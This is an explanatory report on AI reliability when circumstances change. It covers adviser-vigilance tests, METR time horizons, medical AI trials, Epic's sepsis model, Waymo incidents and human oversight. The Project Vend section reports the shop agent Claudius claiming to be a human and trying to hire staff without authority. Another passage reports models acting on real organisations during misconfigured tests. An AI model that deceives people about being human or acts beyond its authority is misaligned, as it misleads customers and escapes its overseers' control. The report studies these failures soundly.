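Grok 4 Fast could solve almost every puzzle by itself, yet it was the least vigilant of the five models. Its score against bad advice alone was −0.52, which means it failed in about 76% of the games that counted. Warning it that the adviser might be malicious helped only partly, while the same warning made Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to fool.

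Robinson and colleagues found no significant relationship between skill and vigilance. They tested only five models, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, and GPT-5 was best at both. But Grok 4 Fast shows that a model can be very good at a task and still fail to notice that someone is misleading it. When players failed puzzles they could have solved alone, they tended to write fewer tokens than they did without advice, so they may have followed the adviser instead of working the puzzle out.

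A later version of the paper repeats the experiment with six newer models and more practical tasks, in which agents browse the web, merge computer code or shop online. The models succeeded in 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate only from 70% to 60% on merging code, but from 75% to zero on web browsing. The web browsing scores under bad advice are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on very few tasks.

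The researchers also had these models estimate the value of the actions that good and bad advisers recommended. On average, the models rated the good advisers' actions clearly higher, so they could often tell good actions from bad ones when they considered each separately. Similarly, ProofGrid found that models wrote proof steps that they rejected when shown the steps alone. Neither version of the advice study tested people, so it is unknown how a human player would have done against the same advisers.

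### Average success and reliability

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attacks takes about four hours. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

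METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%. The hours measure the human labour that the model replaces, and models usually finish much faster, so METR (2026) warned in January against reading such estimates as the time a model can work unattended.

The gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who relies on the result. Even at the shorter horizon, one task in five fails. If failures are independent, five three-hour tasks in a row all succeed only about a third of the time.

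METR's curve makes it possible to estimate the cost of asking for more. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines with length. Horizons of 16 and three hours give $\beta \approx 0.83$. The same curve then puts the 95% horizon at about 27 minutes and the 99% horizon at under four minutes. These are extrapolations and not METR's figures, and very short tasks may not follow the curve. They do show how a model that can do two days' work half the time may be dependable only for very small jobs.

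The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR says that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so success or failure on one or two of them could change the estimate a lot. In March, METR (2026) also found that most reasonable alternative statistical models lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models and often raise the 80% ones. If that holds for Mythos Preview, its success rate falls more steeply with task length than the published figures imply, and the 95% and 99% estimates above are too low.

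A 50% success rate also does not show which attempts fail. If the successes are concentrated on certain tasks, as they were on Millennium-Bench, retrying the other tasks helps little. But a user who learned which tasks the model could do could rely on it for those.

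## Medical decisions when the case or the hospital changes

Medicine is a good field for studying how well AI decisions hold up when circumstances change, because a patient's chart often shows weeks later what the illness was. Researchers have altered exam questions, had AI systems talk with real patients, and tracked one system across hospitals.

An altered exam question usually still contains every fact the model needs, so a wrong answer means the model misread the question, lacked medical knowledge or drew a bad inference. At a new hospital, a system can fail even if its reasoning is sound, because different patients, laboratories and record-keeping change the data it receives.

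### Exam questions without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers used the 68 in which the new option was right. Six models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning each time. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell on the altered questions.

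| Model | Loss in the paper's table | Loss in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table give different figures for three of the models. The table numbers the models and sorts them by size of loss, so the mistake may be there. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, which quotes Bedi, gives the same figures as the text for GPT-4o and Claude. The text and table agree on the other three models, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 63 right answers to 57, and Llama, which went from 55 to 29.

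Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, since the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered version is probably harder. With the original options, a model can stop when it recognises the right one. In the altered version, it has to be sure that all the others are wrong, including some that examiners wrote to be tempting. Exam questions also usually ask for the best option available, so a model may choose the second-best one. The researchers didn't test doctors, whose scores might fall too. Still, a model that loses nearly half its right answers on the altered version must have got many of them by recognising the correct option. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, relied on recognition much less.

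Gu (2025) removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians had judged unanswerable without them. Models given only the text still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o often declined to answer, which was the right response, but when it did answer, it was right about 40% of the time. The models may have remembered the questions or picked up hints in the wording, so some of their right answers on the full test may not have depended on the images either.

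### Ethics cases with one fact changed

In a classic problem of medical ethics, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, and doctors must decide whether to override them. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, and Rabin Medical Center in Israel changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many large language models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. The researchers published the results in July 2025 as *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*.

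They also altered a riddle in which a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer to the original riddle is that the surgeon is his mother. The new version stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

These are the same kind of misreading that o1 made when it answered famous puzzles with the difficulty removed. Overriding the parents could be a reasonable conclusion from the original facts, so the models may have reasoned acceptably about the original case instead of the one they were given. The study's announcement refers only to "many" and "some" models and gives no counts. Models might make the same mistake with an ordinary patient whose symptoms fit a textbook illness except for one detail.

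### Cases that unfold

Exam questions supply all the findings at once. In 2024, Paul Hager and colleagues instead gave several models built on Meta's Llama 2 real hospital records of patients with abdominal pain and let them request examinations and tests. The models diagnosed less accurately than doctors, and changing the order of the information changed their diagnoses. Those models are long out of date, but newer models still have difficulty with incomplete cases.

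In a 2026 study, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. They first gave the models each patient's age, sex and symptoms, then added the physical examination and laboratory results. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain what the doctor knows so far.

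A doctor needs that list to choose the next test. New information can overturn any conclusion at this stage, and a model that settles on one illness too early may never request the test that would rule it out. The failure rate may partly reflect strict marking, though. Medical students compared each answer with a reference work, the MSD Manual, and a list that omits a condition given in the manual could still be useful in practice.

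### Real patients and comparisons with doctors

Google's medical system AMIE did better with real patients. It runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks the patient questions by text chat. In earlier studies with actors as patients, it matched primary care doctors and surpassed them in some respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and placed it in its top three in 75%.

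Three evaluators then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

With 100 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two sets of diagnoses also weren't independent, because the clinicians received AMIE's list before they saw the patient. The clinicians could also examine patients, while AMIE had only the chat.

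A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, and never had to. That is encouraging, but even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, 100 in a row would pass without a stop about 5% of the time. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose main language wasn't English. The researchers tested AMIE only as preparation for a doctor's appointment, so the results support only that use, in similar clinics.

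Models have also outscored doctors on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through such cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, a patient at home has to work out alone which facts matter, while in a written case the writer has already decided this.

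In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of the person's own choice, such as a web search. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the people who chose their own source.

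The models' knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the loss came from the conversation. People often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always accept a correct suggestion. A model that hears only half the symptoms can reach a reasonable conclusion that is still wrong. AMIE asks its own questions and checks its summary with the patient, which may partly explain its better results, though its model was also newer.

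The largest of these studies, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it.

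The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers found 23% lower odds of failure with the model, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinical officer had used the model. Most primary care patients recover with or without the model, so any improvement in diagnosis is hard to detect in outcomes.

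Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses from cases where it had raised its most serious kind of alert, and considered 42 of the responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinical officer could disregard such advice, but a system acting alone would have carried it out. The trial therefore supports using the model as an assistant but provides little evidence about how patients would fare if the model treated them.

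### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Researchers use external validation to check whether a system works outside the place that produced it. They test the finished system on patients whose data the developer did not use, usually at another hospital. The best-known case concerns a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the model in 2018. It gives each hospital patient a risk score, updated every 15 minutes, by adding up weighted entries from the patient's record. It is not a language model and writes no reasoning.

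Researchers usually judge such a score by its area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 60 and 20, and three without it score 50, 30 and 10. The patient who scored 60 has the higher score in three of the six possible pairs, and the patient who scored 20 has it in one, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

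Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, as reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis during their stay, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

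University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it even used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted, since an alert at that point is too late to help.

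So the model's arithmetic was no worse in Michigan, and much of the gap would have appeared at Epic's own test sites if Epic had used the stricter definition. The network in CoinRun likewise learned something that coincided with its intended goal in training. But hospitals also differ. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering over 900,000 cases, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the studies' results was beyond what chance would explain.

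In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a different statistical method and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

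| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who get sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere. The old one had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But a score of 30 still means something different at Michigan than at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's alarm threshold of 37, it would miss many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 catches.

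Most alarms are also still false, because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 Michigan patients in the study, about 41 developed it. The model flagged 25 of them (60%) and 163 of the other 959 (17%), so only 25 of the 188 alarms were right, the 13% in the table. The AUC of 0.82 doesn't reflect this, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the illness is.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between hospitals. The model seems better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that starts in hospital, which is harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, so the AUC of 0.82 doesn't cover them.

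These effects come from changed data, so better reasoning from the same inputs would not remove them. Adjusting the model to local patients may have helped, but all four systems did this, so the study can't show how much. The model's alerts were also live, and a doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders count towards the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert can help make its own prediction correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 model in August 2025.

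### Machines that decide alone within limits

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, but gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

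The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It advises against using the system on pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and on people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision. Engineers call these conditions an operating domain. The conditions keep the system's patients similar to those in its trial, which reduces the risk of distribution shift.

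Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran that trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system caught about 87% of the people with more than mild retinopathy, missing roughly one in eight, and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. A missed patient should be screened again within a year, and a false alarm leads to one visit to a specialist, so an error rate that would be unacceptable in surgery can be acceptable here.

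Refusing poor photographs protects patients from a bad guess, but it can also inconvenience them. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that a similar system, which Google tried in Thai clinics, rejected about a fifth of the images, often because staff could not make the room dark enough for a clear photograph. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist for no medical reason.

Utah began a more ambitious trial in January 2026, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy rules.

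Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals covers 192 drugs and excludes high-risk ones, and physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. The system checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons the patient should not take the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). It can only renew what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Someone else has therefore already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the system has to decide whether there is now a reason not to continue it.

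In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed a prescription against the reviewer's judgement. Two doctors might also disagree on some of these cases, and a second reviewer for each case would show how many. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review.

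Doctors were still reviewing the system's work when these figures came out, so the figures are for supervised decisions. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians responsible for medical licensing in Utah have complained that the programme took them by surprise.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to the patient's health record, and compared this with how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. Without the record, the system may depend on the patient to mention a new drug or a recent kidney problem. If the patient forgets, the system can follow every rule correctly and still renew a drug that has become dangerous, as could a doctor with the same information.

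## Driverless cars and software agents in use

Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, whereas doctors were still checking the AI system's prescription renewals in Utah. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. A record that long includes events too rare to show up in most experiments. Human drivers in the same cities are involved in a crash with a serious injury or death about once in five million miles. A trial of one million miles would therefore have about an 80% chance of including no such crash, even if the car drove no better than a person.

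Mistakes also have real consequences on the road, unlike wasted moves in a game such as ARC-AGI-3. But nobody randomly assigns trips to driverless cars or human drivers, as a controlled experiment would. Companies change their software and service areas while the data is being collected, and outsiders mostly learn about failures that someone filmed or that the law required the company to report.

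### Where the cars may drive

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. At this level the software does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within set areas or conditions, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). These limits are called the car's operating domain. In November 2026 Waymo had 13 operating areas and allowed freeway driving in five of them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

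A map can be used to keep a car off freeways, but the car can still encounter a school bus, a flood or a power cut on the streets where it is allowed to drive. The software has to detect these itself and respond suitably. This is the qualification problem again, because nobody can list in advance everything that might make a permitted street unsuitable.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

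Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types and compared Waymo's rate for each type with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

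The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. The researchers used only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also allowed for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which make up about 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo, by contrast, has to report even minor contact to the regulator.

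Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. Its published reductions imply these totals, which include crashes that were another driver's fault:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

The correction for unreported crashes affects only the first row. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction does not explain most of the difference.

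Another objection is that the human drivers Waymo is compared with include drunk people and people in old cars. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with sober drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, did compare Waymo with people driving newer cars. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for those drivers, and 92% fewer than for drivers of cars of all ages.

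Outside researchers have found similar overall reductions. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But for all crashes, the institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes. The two measures include different crashes, and inconsistencies in which crashes are considered reportable to the police may explain part of the gap.

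Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities that get little snow. The company also says it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The crash totals combine many versions of the software, so a fault in one version may barely affect them. They also exclude traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The company explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the US.)

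The software had to stop for school buses, but it also had to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Two reasonable default rules conflicted, as in the example of Nixon the Quaker and Republican, and the software followed the wrong one.

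Waymo identified the fault in October, installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

But the incidents continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, the NTSB found. This time the car had stopped correctly, and it moved because the worker's answer was wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, which gives some support to Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than people around school buses.

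In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but there may have been incidents that didn't lead to a citation. The software may still have had the original fault, or the later incidents may have had other causes, such as the remote worker's mistake.

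In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman writes that the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. Agreeing would have limited the cars' operating domain to other hours until the company had shown that the correction worked.

### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed and cars stood waiting in the road, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

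Each car's request for remote help was reasonable by itself. Remote help works when a few cars need it at a time, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the stationary cars made congestion worse while police and fire crews directed traffic by hand. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, returned them to depots in groups, and resumed service the next evening. It also announced a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

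### Floods and roadworks in 2026

In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road.

Waymo's software sometimes failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the service resumed, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets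 too, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

California's freeway ban is consistent with the crash statistics, which cover only surface streets. Entering a construction zone can be dangerous even if nobody gets hurt the first few times. Raw crash counts are also a poor guide to safety. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

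### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, which they named Claudius, had to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, setting prices and dealing with customers over the chat service Slack. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

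Claudius lost money in this first phase. Employees talked it into selling goods at a loss, including tungsten cubes, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The new setup always showed Claudius what it had paid for its stock and let it collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Prices and waiting times went up, but they were more realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

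Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In one message, Cash also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80. Anthropic suspects that Cash was little help as a manager because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

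Some of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, though the plan might have been acceptable for another product. The agents dropped the plan when a second employee told them about the law.

In other cases, Claudius accepted people's claims too easily. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted the claim. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. After another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that employee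 as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

The trial can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. People helped the agents run the shop by stocking the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase.

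Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested the setups from both phases in their newsroom and, Anthropic says, also found ways to get products for free. Like Anthropic's employees, the reporters were trying to break the system, so neither trial shows how often ordinary customers would cheat it.

### Mistaking a real setting for a test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models had acted on real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The actions alone do not show whether the models took the setting to be a simulation. A model that did may have reasoned correctly from a false premise. But if a model had detected signs that the organisations were real and continued anyway, better information about its setting would not have been enough to prevent the harm. A model's reasoning trace could help distinguish these explanations, but it may not accurately describe what caused the actions.

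### Noticing a change and stopping

Physical conditions and other traffic caused most of the cars' failures, while the shop's problems came mainly from what people told the agents or asked them to do.

| Circumstance | Did the system recognise it? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, autumn 2025 | Yes, it first stopped or slowed | Drove on |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It stopped and asked for help | Drove on after a wrong answer |
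| Dark traffic lights | Yes | Usually crossed, sometimes stopped and waited |
| Flooded lane on a faster road | Yes, as a possible danger | Slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway construction zone | Often not | Drove in |
| Illegal onion contract | Not until someone explained the law | Prepared to agree, then cancelled |
| False claim about a vote | No | Accepted it |

In several of the road cases, the car detected what was unusual but then did the wrong thing. Better sensors would not have corrected the school bus fault, because the software had already detected the bus. The shop agents more often failed to detect that anything was wrong. But this comparison depends on which incidents became public. School buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and Anthropic chose which of its shop's errors to publish.

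A car that is unsure can usually stop, which is safer than driving on, but during the power cut the stopped cars blocked the streets. A shop agent causes less disruption when it pauses to check the facts before making an offer. Anthropic's new procedure made Claudius check prices and delivery times first. It didn't help with the onion contract, because nobody had told the agents to check whether a contract was legal.

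## Whether human supervision catches the errors

Companies and lawmakers often rely on people to catch AI systems' errors, but people make mistakes too, as Waymo's remote worker did about the school bus in Austin. Researchers have measured how often people catch these errors, mostly in experiments where a person gets advice from an AI system and makes the final decision.

### What supervisors do and what they need

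Supervision takes three main forms. A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, as with Claudius's purchases. A person can watch the system and step in if something goes wrong, like the physician who followed AMIE's conversations with patients. A person can also audit decisions afterwards, as experts did when they reviewed 1,000 of the model's responses in the Kenyan trial.

A person who must approve each decision can stop an error before it does harm, but every decision then has to wait for them. Someone who monitors decisions as they happen can cover more of them but has to notice an error while there is still time to act. An auditor can spend as long as a case needs but comes too late to prevent the harm, and usually sees only a sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes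 a sample of about 300.

All three kinds of supervisor need time, information, skill and authority. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote workers received more requests than they could answer promptly. A doctor who has to approve a prescription renewal without the patient's record lacks information that skill can't replace. A clerk who has to justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, has little real authority to refuse.

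Supervisors also make mistakes of their own. Suppose a share $e$ of a system's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those but spoils a share $f$ of the right ones. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

so review reduces errors only if $ec > (1-e)f$. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer can spoil up to 5.6% of the right decisions before doing more harm than good. If the system improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore make a better system worse. (This counts all errors equally. Review can still be worthwhile if it prevents deaths and adds only minor mistakes.)

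### People and AI systems together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

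The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. One study in the collection used the same display and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In classifying hotel reviews as real or fake, the system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, the system was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system's advice.

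The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a decision. They seemed to do better than either alone when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be chance. However, these experiments predate today's language models, and few of them divided the work so that each side did what it was better at. An organisation also has to know which side is better before it can drop the other, and that may change when the cases change.

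In August 2026, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* used these results to argue that doctors who oversee AI may soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of its four authors have financial interests in medical AI companies.

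### When the conversation loses the answer

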